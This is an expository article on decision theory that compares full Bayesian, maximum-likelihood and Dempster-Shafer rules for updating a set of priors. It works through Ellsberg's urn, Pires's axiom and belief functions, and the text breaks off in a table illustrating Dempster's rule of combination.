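# Full Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and Dempster-Shafer rules for updating a set of priors

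## Sets of priors and the question of how to update them

In decision theory, a prior is the probability distribution an agent holds before receiving news, and updating means replacing the prior with a new distribution in light of that news. In the standard theory, an agent has exactly one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. But an agent often lacks good grounds for settling on one distribution, and economists and statisticians have long studied agents who hold a set of priors. The standard theory offers little guidance on how to update a set, and two agents with the same set and the same news can make opposite choices if they follow different proposed rules.

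### One prior and Bayes' rule

A state of the world is one complete way the uncertain matter might turn out, and an event is a set of states. An act f is an option that gives the agent a payoff f(s) in each state s. A utility function u measures how much the agent values each payoff, and the agent's prior p assigns each state a probability p(s). The agent ranks acts by their expected utility, which is the sum of p(s) times u(f(s)) over all states.

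When the agent learns that an event E has occurred, Bayes' rule requires it to drop every state outside E and divide the probability of each remaining state by p(E), so that the probabilities again sum to one. The relative odds of states inside E do not change.

The case for a single prior rests largely on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage proposed axioms for preferences among acts and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution. An observer can therefore infer this distribution from the person's choices.

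### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people make deliberate, orderly choices from which no observer could infer probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, give the version of his urn counterexample that most later authors use. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other sixty are black or yellow. The number of black balls could be anything from zero to sixty, and the agent does not know it. The agent chooses among bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

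Red has probability 1/3. If black has probability b, yellow has probability 2/3 - b, so every prior that fits the description of the urn has the form (1/3, b, 2/3 - b), with b between 0 and 2/3. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the expected utility of a bet is its chance of winning.

| Bet | Red pays | Black pays | Yellow pays | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
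| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | b | 0 |
| Red-or-yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1 - b | 1/3 |
| Black-or-yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People typically choose red over black when offered the first two bets, and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow when offered the last two. Machina and Siniscalchi report that experimenters have confirmed both preferences. The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets whose chance of winning is known.

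No single prior yields both choices. Taking red over black requires 1/3 > b. Taking black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow requires 2/3 > 1 - b, which is to say b > 1/3. Nor does it help to suppose that the agent distrusts the count of red balls and gives red some other probability, since the first choice still requires red to be likelier than black and the second still requires the opposite. (Yellow appears in both of the last two bets and cancels.)

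### Judging an act by its worst prior

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in its journal version in 1989, proposed the explanation on which most of the updating literature builds. The agent has too little information to form one prior, so it treats a set of priors, C, as possible. Being averse to uncertainty, it then values each act at the lowest expected utility that any prior in C gives it:

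value of f = minimum, over all p in C, of the expected utility of f under p.

This is maxmin expected utility. For the urn, if C is the full range of b from 0 to 2/3, the last column of the table gives the value of each bet. The agent then makes both of Ellsberg's choices using the same set and criterion. It takes red over black because red is worth 1/3 and black 0, and it takes black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow because black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 and red-or-yellow 1/3.

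Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the formula is equivalent to a short list of axioms, most of which are familiar: the agent can rank all acts consistently, its preferences have no sudden jumps, and it likes one act at least as much as another if, in every state, it likes what the first pays at least as much as what the second pays. The interesting change is to the independence axiom of standard theory, which says that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. A mixture gives the agent, in each state, a lottery between what the two acts being mixed pay there.

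The urn shows why an ambiguity-averse agent would reject the full independence axiom. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case. A half-and-half mixture of the two wins with probability b/2 + (2/3 - b)/2, which equals 1/3 whatever b is, so the agent strictly prefers this hedge to either bet alone. Mixing the yellow bet with itself leaves its value at 0. The two bets were equally good, but they are no longer equally good after each is mixed with the yellow bet, which violates independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore kept independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which pays the same in every state and so provides no hedge. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

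Their theorem is that a preference satisfies these axioms exactly when the maxmin formula represents it with some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. A closed set includes its own boundary, and a convex set includes every average of its members; the range of b has both properties. If the agent is not indifferent among all acts, the set of priors is unique.

The set C is derived from the agent's choices, and the axioms don't require it to match the physical possibilities. An agent that considers only compositions with between 15 and 45 black balls has b running from 1/6 to 1/2. It values the black bet at 1/6 and red-or-yellow at 1/2, and still makes both of Ellsberg's choices, as does an agent with any other closed range of b that extends to both sides of 1/3. A narrower range makes the agent less pessimistic. Ellsberg describes people as acting as if bad outcomes were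 somewhat likelier than their best estimates suggest, which seems closer to the narrow range than the full one. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow a second reading, in which C is the list of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open. The difference between the two readings matters once new information arrives, because evidence can bear on which distribution is the true one. The calculations below use the full range because it gives the simplest numbers.

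### Why one prior leaves little choice

Under Savage's axioms, an agent that has learnt E can rank two acts f and g using preferences it already has. Pires (2002) describes the construction in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. It uses any third act h to form two composite acts. If E occurs, the first composite yields what f yields and the second yields what g yields. Otherwise, both yield what h yields. The agent is defined as preferring f to g given E if it prefers the first composite to the second.

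The definition works only if the choice of h makes no difference. Savage's second postulate, usually called the sure-thing principle, guarantees this by requiring that the ranking of two acts that agree outside E not depend on their outcomes there. Savage, in *The sure-thing principle*, motivated the idea with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Liu, in *The sure-thing principle and P2*, shows that the postulate is strictly stronger than the informal principle Savage had in mind. Updating needs the stronger version, because it makes "prefers f to g given E" well defined.

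With a single prior, the postulate holds by arithmetic. When the expected utility of the second composite is subtracted from that of the first, the terms outside E cancel, leaving the sum over the states s in E of p(s)(u(f(s)) - u(g(s))). Dividing this sum by p(E) doesn't change its sign, and it turns each p(s) into the probability that Bayes' rule assigns. So the agent's existing ranking, restricted to what happens inside E, is the ranking by expected utility under the Bayesian posterior.

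This does not prove that the agent must update by Bayes' rule. Pires points out that Savage's derivation does not cover updating, and that Bayes' rule is the consensus view of how to complete it. The missing premise is that the agent still ranks acts after the news as it did before. Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, cites a result by Epstein and LeBreton that shows how strong this premise can be. If an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, and also satisfies dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan judged best beforehand still be judged best when the time comes to carry it out, then its updating must be Bayesian. An agent who wants to make Ellsberg's choices will therefore have to give something up, and it may be dynamic consistency.

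### Why a set of priors leaves the question open

Let E be the event that the ball is not yellow, f the bet on red and g the bet on black. The third act h matters only through what it pays on yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the two composites are the bets on red and on black, and the agent prefers red. If yellow pays $100, the composites are the bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, and the agent prefers black-or-yellow. Ellsberg's pair of choices therefore violates the sure-thing principle, and any set of priors that reproduces the choices reproduces the violation.

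The preference reverses as the payoff on yellow rises. Let that payoff have utility t, between 0 and 1. The composite built on red has expected utility 1/3 + t(2/3 - b), which is lowest when there are no yellow balls (b = 2/3), where it equals 1/3. The composite built on black has expected utility b + t(2/3 - b), which is lowest when there are no black balls (b = 0), where it equals 2t/3. So the agent prefers red when t is below 1/2 and black when t is above it. Under a single prior, the two expected utilities would differ by 1/3 - b at every t. With the set, the agent evaluates the red composite by a prior in which yellow is impossible and the black composite by one in which yellow has probability 2/3, so the shared payoff on yellow no longer cancels.

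Suppose someone draws the ball and truthfully announces that it is not yellow. The agent's earlier preferences do not settle whether it now prefers the bet on red or the bet on black, because they favour one or the other depending on the payoff assigned to yellow, which has just been ruled out. One could fix that payoff by convention, but the convention would then serve as an updating rule and need its own defence.

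### Two steps where there used to be one

The announcement rules out yellow. It also seems to be evidence about the urn's composition, because the prior with parameter b gave it a probability of 1/3 + b, which ranges from 1/3 if the urn has no black balls to 1 if it has no yellow ones.

Wang distinguishes learning which state has occurred from learning which probability law governs the states, and observes that the distinction makes no practical difference for a Bayesian. For example, suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that all sixty unknown balls are yellow and that all sixty are black. The news is three times as probable in the second case, so the odds move to three to one in favour of black. The probability of red is now 1/4 times 1, plus 3/4 times 1/3, which is 1/2. The agent would get the same answer by averaging the two compositions at the start into the single prior (1/3, 1/3,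 1/3) and applying Bayes' rule once, since 1/3 divided by 2/3 is also 1/2. With one prior, the ordinary calculation already includes inference about the urn.

An agent with only a set of priors has assigned no probabilities to the compositions, so it has none to revise after the announcement. It needs some other principle to decide how the announcement changes the set. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, describes updating as a procedure that may involve two steps. The agent first uses the announcement to judge which priors are still plausible and discards the rest, then applies Bayes' rule to each remaining prior. Hardly anyone disputes the second step, but there is real disagreement about the first, because a prior that gave the announcement a probability of 1/3 made it less likely than rival priors did but has not been refuted.

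A rule for choosing which priors to keep can also consider more than how probable each prior made the news. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff apply Bayes' rule to a subset of the priors that depends partly on the choice the agent faces, including the available acts and the one the agent had chosen.

Three rules have received most of the attention. Full Bayesian updating, also called prior-by-prior updating, applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. Dempster-Shafer conditioning starts with a belief function rather than a set of priors. A belief function assigns weight to sets of states instead of single states, and the rule conditions it using a formula that follows from Arthur Dempster's rule for combining bodies of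 evidence.

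## Updating every prior, and the axiom of Pires

Under full Bayesian updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each prior p in C. The resulting distributions form the updated set, C/E, and the agent values each act at its lowest expected utility over C/E.

Bayes' rule divides by p(E), so it can't update a prior that gave E probability zero. In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern (1998) drop such priors and condition all the others on E. Even a prior that gave E a probability of one in a million stays in the set, and its updated version can determine the value of an act as easily as any other.

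In the urn, E is the event that the ball is not yellow. The prior with parameter b gives E a probability of 1/3 + b, so its updated probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + b) = 1/(1 + 3b), and its updated probability of black is 3b/(1 + 3b). As b rises from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red is therefore worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0, so the agent takes red, whatever yellow would have paid. Yet when yellow paid $100, the agent preferred black before the draw.

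Every prior agreed beforehand that red had probability 1/3, and the announcement has spread their opinions over everything from 1/3 to 1. (This is not yet dilation, in which the range widens whichever piece of news arrives. Had the ball been yellow, every prior that allowed for the news would have put red at 0.)

Although the set contains infinitely many priors, the agent only needs to update the extreme ones to find an act's lowest value. The urn has two, b = 0 and b = 2/3. If a prior is an average of p and q, its updated version is an average of the updated p and the updated q, with the weights shifted towards whichever made E more probable. For the equal average of the urn's two extreme priors, the weights become 1/4 and 3/4, as they did for the Bayesian who thought those two compositions equally likely, and the probability of red is again 1/2. Because updating turns averages into averages,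 the updated set is convex, and the lowest value of any act over it occurs at the updated version of an extreme prior.

### Updating in steps or all at once

Suppose the agent learns first that B has occurred and later that D has too. After the first piece of news, a prior p gives each state s in B the probability p(s)/p(B). After the second, the agent divides the probability of each state in both B and D by the current probability of D, which is p(B and D)/p(B). The p(B) cancels and leaves p(s)/p(B and D), the same result as learning both facts together. The agent keeps a prior through both stages if p(B) and the probability of D given B are both positive, which is true exactly when p(B and D) is positive. So the agent also keeps the same priors, whichever fact comes first.

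Grove and Halpern make this property one of their postulates for updating, and observe that maximum-likelihood updating lacks it. An agent can also lose it by recording only the lowest probability of each event, discarding the set, and rebuilding a set from those lowest probabilities when the next piece of news arrives. Pires credits Jean-Yves Jaffray with the result that the lowest probabilities may not be enough to recover the updated set, even where they were enough to recover the original one. The rebuilt set can then contain distributions that no prior in C leads to, and the order of the news starts to matter, so the agent has to keep the whole set after each update.

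### Preferences before and after the news

Pires gave the rule of updating every prior a complete foundation in preferences, after several writers had recommended it. Savage constructed the agent's preferences given an event E from its earlier ones, but this method breaks down for an agent with a set of priors. Pires instead assumes that the agent has a separate ranking of acts for every event E, the ranking it would have if it knew E, and asks how these conditional rankings should relate to the original one.

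Eight of Pires's nine axioms constrain each conditional ranking. Six, A1 and A4 to A8, are the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler applied to the ranking given E. A8 rules out an agent that is indifferent among all acts. Pires adds A2 and A3. Under A2, only payoffs in states in E matter once the agent knows E, which is the main part of consequentialism. Under A3, the agent ranks sure payoffs the same way in every state and after every piece of news, so information changes its beliefs but not its tastes.

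Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem implies that an agent satisfying these axioms has a closed, convex set of distributions C_E for each event E. After learning E, the agent values each act at its lowest expected utility over C_E. A3 makes the utility function the same for every E, and A8 makes each C_E unique.

But the eight axioms put almost no restriction on how C_E relates to C. An agent might start with the full range of b, learn that the ball is not yellow, and become certain that it is black. Its rankings before and after would both be maxmin rankings, so the connection between them has to come from A9.

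### The axiom that connects them

The conditional certainty equivalent of an act f is the sure payoff y that the agent, once told E, finds exactly as good as f. A9 concerns a composite act that yields what f yields if E occurs and yields y otherwise:

if f is indifferent to y given E, then "f on E, y otherwise" is indifferent to y beforehand.

In symbols, f ∼_E y implies (f on E, y off E) ∼ y. The axiom applies to every event that is not null. An event is null if the payoffs on it never affect the agent's original ranking.

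The urn provides a check of A9. Let yellow pay a utility of t, between 0 and 1. With the full range of b, the composite built on the red bet is worth 1/3 before updating, whatever t is, and the composite built on the black bet is worth 2t/3. A9 requires each composite to be worth t exactly when t is the conditional value of its bet. For the red bet, 1/3 = t only at t = 1/3, and for the black bet, 2t/3 = t only at t = 0. Full Bayesian updating gives these conditional values, and no others satisfy the axiom.

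Pires says that her agent's indifference in A9 does not come from reasoning by cases. In that reasoning, the agent holds something as good as y if E occurs and y itself if E does not occur, so it holds something as good as y either way. She has good reason not to rely on this argument, because it would work equally well if both acts paid some other amount off E, provided that they paid the same amount. Cheng states that unrestricted version as a separate axiom and notes that maxmin agents violate it. For example, the black bet is as good as nothing given "not yellow". If yellow pays $100 in both cases, the black bet becomes a bet on black-or-yellow, worth 2/3, while nothing becomes a bet on yellow, worth 0.

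Pires herself explains why someone who makes Ellsberg's choices can accept A9. The agent evaluates a composite using the prior that makes it worst, which depends on both the probability of E and how that probability is divided among the states in E. If the payoff off E differs from what f is worth given E, the agent has a reason to move the probability of E up or down, and this can lead it to a prior that is not the worst one inside E. If the payoff off E equals that value, the probability of E makes no difference under the prior that is worst inside E, so the agent can be as pessimistic about f beforehand as it will be afterwards. A9 requires the two rankings to agree only in this second case.

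This axiom's main rival, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom for maximum-likelihood updating, has the same form but assigns the best available payoff outside E instead of y.

### From the rule to the axiom, and back

Proposition 1 of Pires shows that an agent that updates every prior by Bayes' rule satisfies A9. It also shows that an agent that satisfies A9 and the other axioms must update every prior this way, provided that every prior gave E a positive probability.

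To go from the rule to the axiom, let y be the conditional certainty equivalent of f. Under any prior p, the expected utility of the composite is a weighted average:

p(E) × (expected utility of f under p, given E) + (1 - p(E)) × u(y).

Since u(y) is the lowest conditional expected utility that any prior gives f, the quantity in the first bracket is at least u(y) under every prior. The composite's expected utility is an average of that quantity and u(y), so it is also at least u(y). Under the prior that is worst for f given E, both quantities equal u(y), and so does their average. The minimum over the set is therefore u(y), as A9 requires. For the red bet, the averages are 5/9 at b = 0, 4/9 at b = 1/3 and 1/3 at b = 2/3, and the last equals the bet's conditional value.

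The other direction has two parts, and both use the theorem that some plane separates a closed convex set from any point outside it. Here the points are probability distributions, and a plane corresponds to an act because expected utility is linear in probabilities. So if a distribution lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some act has strictly lower expected utility under that distribution than under every member of the set.

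Suppose first that C_E is missing p', the update of some prior p in C. By the theorem, some act f has lower expected utility under p' than under every member of C_E. Let y be the conditional certainty equivalent of f according to C_E. Under p, the expected utility of the composite is a weighted average of u(y) and the expected utility of f under p', which is below u(y) and has positive weight. The composite is therefore worse than y beforehand, and A9 fails. For example, an agent that hears "not yellow" and keeps only the prior with no yellow balls values the black bet at 2/3, but the composite that pays 2/3 on yellow was worth only 4/9 beforehand.

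Now suppose that the agent has gained a distribution, so that C_E contains some p'' that is not the updated version of any prior. The updated set is closed and convex when every prior gives E positive probability, so some act f has a lower value under p'' than under every updated prior. The agent's conditional value for f, u(y), is at most the value of f under p'', so it is below the value of f under every updated prior. Under each prior, the composite therefore averages u(y) with something strictly larger, so before E is learned the agent prefers the composite to y, and A9 fails in the opposite direction. For example, if the urn agent came to think after the announcement that red might have a probability of only 1/6, it would value the red bet at 1/6, whereas the composite with 1/6 on yellow was worth 1/3 before the announcement.

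Under A9, the agent cannot become more optimistic by dropping a prior or more pessimistic by adding one, so C_E = C/E.

The close fit depends on the maxmin form of the preferences. In *Updating Choquet Beliefs*, Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey applied A9 to Choquet expected utility, in which the agent weighs payoffs by a capacity, a measure of likelihood that need not be additive. They derived a corresponding update rule for capacities. In *Reexamination on updating Choquet beliefs*, Horie (2013) gave a counterexample in which preferences updated by that rule violate A9, and showed that a weaker axiom is enough to restore the result.

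### Finding the worst conditional expectation

A9 also supplies a way to calculate. Write t for the unknown conditional value of f. The axiom then becomes an equation with t on both sides:

t = minimum, over all p in C, of [sum over s in E of p(s)u(f(s)) + (1 - p(E))t].

If every prior gives E positive probability, the only solution is the value of f under full Bayesian updating. Pires points out that Jaffray proved this in 1994, and that one direction of her theorem was implicit in his result. Jaffray used a broader criterion, due to Hurwicz, that values an act at a weighted combination of its lowest and highest expected utility.

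Subtracting t from both sides gives a tidier form:

0 = minimum, over all p in C, of the sum over s in E of p(s)(u(f(s)) - t).

This is Peter Walley's generalised Bayes rule, which he derived from a theory of betting in which the prices a person will pay reflect their uncertainty. As de Cooman and Zaffalon explain in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, a person's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price below which they are always willing to buy it, and the conditional version is the price they would pay after learning E. The sum in the equation is the expected gain from buying f at price t if the purchase is cancelled when E does not occur. For consistency, Walley requires this expected gain to be exactly zero in the worst case when t is the conditional price.

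As an example of the equation, suppose an act pays a utility of 1 on red and 0.4 on black, the news is again "not yellow", and b has its full range. For a trial value t, the composite has expected utility 1/3 + 0.4b + t(2/3 - b), and the agent finds the b that minimizes it.

| Trial value t, paid on yellow | Worst b | Value of the composite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | any | 0.60 |
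| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.60 |

The composite is worth more than t in the first three rows and less than t in the last. The two are equal at t = 0.6, which is the conditional value. Direct updating gives the same result, since at b = 2/3 the updated probabilities are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, and 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.6.

The worst prior for an act before the news need not be the worst one afterward, so an agent can't find the act's conditional value by updating only the prior that was worst before. In the table, if yellow pays nothing, the worst prior before the news has no black balls. An agent that updated only that prior would conclude that the ball must be red and value the act at 1.

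The equation saves no work in a problem this small, but it helps when the set of priors is large. A conditional expectation is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both vary with the prior, which makes it awkward to minimise. For a fixed t, the expression inside the minimum is linear in p, so the agent can solve a series of easier problems, adjusting t until the minimum is zero. Statisticians who study how far conclusions depend on the choice of prior use the same method, which Pires traces to Michael Lavine.

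There is only one solution because raising t by d lowers the sum by p(E) × d under each prior. If p(E) is never below some positive number, the minimum falls steadily as t rises and crosses zero once. Convexity, a weaker requirement than Walley's consistency, also yields a single solution when the lowest probability of the event is positive. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) shows that under two still weaker requirements, the equation remains a necessary condition but may have several solutions, even when that lowest probability is positive.

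### Events that some priors rule out

Suppose the black balls in the urn come only in pairs, one plain and one marked with a star. The number of pairs is unknown and may be zero. Someone draws a ball and announces that it is black. Every prior with b above 0, after updating, gives the star a probability of 1/2. The prior with b = 0 gave the announcement probability zero, so full Bayesian updating drops it. The updated set therefore contains a single distribution, under which a bet on the star is worth 1/2.

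A9 does not imply this answer. If the agent's conditional value for the bet is t, the composite pays 1 on a starred ball, 0 on a plain black one and t otherwise. Its expected utility is b/2 + t(1 - b), which equals t + b(1/2 - t). For any t up to 1/2, the minimum is t, at b = 0. An agent that valued the bet at 0.3, or at 0, would therefore satisfy the axiom too, and only values above 1/2 violate it.

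If some priors give E probability zero, the proof fails at the step showing that C_E contains no distributions outside C/E. That step needs the composite to be strictly better than y under every prior, but a prior that gives E probability zero makes the two equally good. The step showing that C_E contains every updated prior still holds, so the theorem of Pires guarantees only that C/E is contained in C_E. The original preferences then no longer determine the conditional ones, and an observer has to look at the conditional choices to know C_E.

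The agent's preferences show whether an event avoids this problem. It does if the agent would always strictly prefer a better payoff on that event and a worse one elsewhere to the worse payoff for sure. Cheng calls such events strictly nonnull and restricts the simplified version of the theorem to them. "The ball is black" is not strictly nonnull, because a bet on black is worth 0 under the full range of b, the same as getting 0 for sure.

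Working in Walley's tradition, Miranda (2008) shows in *Updating coherent previsions on finite spaces* that, when there are finitely many states, the conditional values consistent with a given set of priors lie between two extremes. The higher extreme, regular extension, updates every prior that gives E positive probability, and gives 1/2 for the star. The lower extreme, natural extension, values an act at its worst payoff in E whenever the lowest probability of E is zero, and gives 0. When there is only one conditioning problem, every value between the two is also consistent, which matches the range that A9 permits.

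Natural extension can discard things the agent already knew. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) describes two coin throws that must both be heads or both be tails, with nothing known about which. If the first throw comes up heads, regular extension makes the agent certain that the second did too, because every prior that allowed heads on the first throw gives heads on the second probability one after updating. Natural extension still treats tails on the second throw as possible, because some prior gave heads on the first throw probability zero, so the agent loses the information that the throws must match. De Cooman and Zaffalon mention that Walley's model for learning from counts uses regular extension, since natural extension would not allow any conclusions in that model.

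If every prior gives E probability zero, none can be conditioned on E, and full Bayesian updating returns an empty set. The agent still has conditional preferences, because Pires assumes them at the outset, but A9 does not apply to null events, and nothing else connects those preferences to the agent's earlier ones.

### Is it cautious to keep every prior?

Pires thinks updating every prior is the most appropriate rule for an agent who judges acts by their worst expected utility. She argues that such an agent is likely to be conservative and would not reject a probability measure "unless he is sure that it cannot be the true probability measure". She concedes that critics can call the rule extreme, because the agent keeps using priors that gave a very small probability to what happened.

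The objection looks mild after a single draw from the urn, since every composition gave "not yellow" a probability of at least 1/3. Suppose instead that someone draws ten times, returning the ball each time, and never draws yellow. Let C contain, for each composition, the prior that assigns it probability 1, together with all averages of those priors. The run has probability (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049, under the prior for the composition with no black balls, and probability 1 under the prior for the composition with no yellow balls. Full Bayesian updating keeps both priors, so the agent still values a bet that the next ball will be black at 0.

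The objection depends on comparing the two priors. A low probability alone doesn't count against a prior, because any detailed record is improbable. A fair coin gives every particular sequence of a hundred tosses a probability below 1 in 10^30, and that low probability alone is no reason to reject fairness. Cheng accordingly describes an agent who would like to discard priors that gave the event a very low probability and keep those that gave it close to the highest probability in the set. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, also treats full Bayesian updating as a special case of a wider rule, under which the agent gives up the conditional beliefs it is least confident in.

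The appeal to conservatism is weaker than it first looks. Caution in the maxmin model concerns how the agent values acts given a set of distributions, and A1 to A8 allow an equally cautious agent to end up with any C_E. Caution about which priors to discard is a separate trait, which A9 adds. An agent could reasonably have one without the other. For example, a nervous investor might plan for the worst of the scenarios still under consideration but be quick to drop discredited ones.

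The strength of the defence seems to depend on what the priors represent. de Cooman and Zaffalon describe one interpretation, which they do not themselves adopt, on which the person has an ideal prior but nobody has had the time or resources to identify it. The set then lists the candidates, and a sound conclusion must hold for all of them. On this reading, keeping every prior is right, because ten draws from an urn are evidence about the urn and don't show which prior the person would have settled on after longer reflection. But if the set lists candidate descriptions of the urn, the draws are evidence about which description is correct, and a rule that ignores a ratio of 59,049 to 1 discards that evidence. The phrase "true probability measure" suggests the second reading, on which the defence is weakest.

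Other axioms for the rule have the same difficulty. Bas van Fraassen had shown that an agent with one prior must use Bayes' rule if it meets two mild conditions: it becomes certain of what it has learnt, and its answer doesn't depend on how finely it describes the possibilities. Grove and Halpern applied these conditions to sets of priors and found that many other rules satisfy both, including maximum-likelihood updating and a rule that keeps only the priors that were already certain of E. They needed seven postulates to single out full Bayesian updating. One requires the agent to update each prior separately and then pool the results, which rules out comparing likelihoods from the start. They did not find all seven compelling, and they thought it plausible that maximum-likelihood updating would suit some circumstances.

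A defender can reply that the fault in the ten-draw case lies with the set. The agent doesn't learn because C contains a prior that gives black balls zero probability, and Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero as long as the evidence is consistent with it. The agent could instead start with priors that split their probability between two compositions, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls, and give the former a weight of anywhere from 1/10 to 9/10. At the start, a bet on black is worth 2/3 × 1/10, or about 0.07. After ten draws without yellow, even the prior that began with a weight of 9/10 on the no-black composition gives it only 9/59,058, and the bet is worth just under 2/3. The agent has learnt a great deal while keeping every prior. However, it had to rule out the dogmatic priors before seeing any evidence, and the axioms don't specify which priors to exclude.

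## Belief functions and Dempster-Shafer conditioning

Dempster, a statistician, published the mathematics of belief functions in 1967 and 1968, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on it in a 1976 book. With a belief function, an agent can assign weight 2/3 to the ball being "black or yellow" without taking a view on how that weight divides between the two colours.

A mass function records such weights by assigning non-negative masses, summing to one, to non-empty sets of states. The mass on a set is weight that the agent has not committed to any smaller part of it. For the urn, the mass is 1/3 on {red}, 2/3 on {black, yellow}, and zero on every other set.

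The mass function determines two numbers for each event A. The belief in A, Bel(A), is the total mass on subsets of A. The plausibility of A, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that overlap A, and it equals 1 - Bel(not-A).

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

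The beliefs are the lowest chances of winning that the maxmin agent used in Ellsberg's choices, and the plausibilities are the highest.

### Capacities and cores

A belief function is one kind of capacity. A capacity v assigns 0 to the empty event, 1 to the whole set of states, and at least as much to an event as to any event it contains, but it need not be additive. In the urn, for example, black and yellow each get 0 while "black or yellow" gets 2/3. A capacity is convex if v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. Every belief function is convex.

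The core of a capacity is the set of probability distributions that give every event at least the weight the capacity gives it. A distribution in the urn's core must give red at least 1/3 and "black or yellow" at least 2/3. Since these minimums sum to one, red gets exactly 1/3 and black and yellow can split the remaining 2/3 in any way, so the core is the set C with the full range of b. The set with b limited to the range from 1/6 to 1/2 is also the core of a belief function, with mass 1/3 on red, 1/6 on black, 1/6 on yellow and 1/3 on {black, yellow}.

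Convex capacities are a broader class than belief functions. Suppose there are three states and the agent knows only that none has a probability above 1/2. The lowest probability is 0 for each single state and 1/2 for each pair. This capacity is convex, but no mass function produces it, because each pair would need mass 1/2 and the three masses would sum to more than one.

Some sets of priors are not the core of any convex capacity. Take two fair coins that may be linked in some unknown way. Each lands heads with probability 1/2, but the lowest probability of at least one head is 1/2 (the coins might always match) and the lowest probability of two heads is 0 (they might always differ). Convexity would require these two lowest probabilities to sum to at least 1/2 + 1/2, but they sum to only 1/2. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* states more generally that lowest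 probabilities taken over sets of priors can express strictly more than belief functions can.

Even when the lowest probabilities form a belief function, its core may be larger than the set of priors that produced it. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013, dating from 1990) gives an example with three states a, b and c, where a and b are known to be equally likely, each with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. The belief function preserves the two ranges but not the equality. An act that gains 1 on a and loses 1 on b has an expected value of 0 under every original prior, but the core includes a distribution with 1/4 on a and 1/2 on b, under which the act's expected value is -1/4.

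### Valuing an act with a capacity

The Choquet integral extends expected utility to capacities. The value of an act is a weighted sum of its payoffs. The weight on each payoff is the capacity of the event that the act yields at least that much, minus the capacity of the event that it yields strictly more.

Suppose an act pays utility 1 on black, 0.5 on yellow and 0.2 on red. The capacity of getting at least 1 is v(black) = 0, so 1 has weight 0. The capacity of getting at least 0.5 is v(black or yellow) = 2/3, so 0.5 has weight 2/3. The agent is certain to get at least 0.2, so 0.2 has the remaining weight of 1/3. The act's value is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.4.

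The maxmin rule gives the same number. Under the prior with parameter b, the act's expected utility is 0.4 + 0.5b, which is lowest at b = 0. The two methods agree for every convex capacity because of a lemma that Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, credit to Chateauneuf and Jaffray. For any chain of events, each contained in the next, the core of a convex capacity contains a distribution that gives every event in the chain exactly the capacity's weight. The Choquet integral is computed from events of the form "the utility is at least x", which form such a chain, so the integral equals the expected utility under that distribution. No other member of the core gives the act a lower expected utility, because every member gives each of these events at least as much probability.

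An agent whose set of priors is the core of a convex capacity can be described by either the set or the capacity, so one can compare update rules for capacities with update rules for sets.

### Dempster's rule of combination

The rule for conditioning is a special case of a rule for merging two bodies of evidence, each with its own mass function. The merging rule pairs every set in the first mass function with every set in the second and assigns the product of their masses to their intersection. If the intersection is empty, the two sets contradict each other, and the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining masses by one minus the total conflict, so that they again sum to one.

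Suppose a witness glimpses the ball from the urn and reports that it is black. The witness is reliable with probability 4/5; otherwise the report tells us nothing about the colour. This gives mass 4/5 to {black} and 1/5 to the set of all three colours.

| From the urn | From the witness | Intersection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 1/3 | Black, 4/5 | Empty | 4/15 |
| Red, 1/3 | Any colour, 1/5 | Red | 1/15 |
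| Black or yellow, 2/3 | Black, 4/5 | Black | 8/15 |
| Black or yellow, 2/3 | Any colour, 1/5 | Black or yellow | 2/15 |

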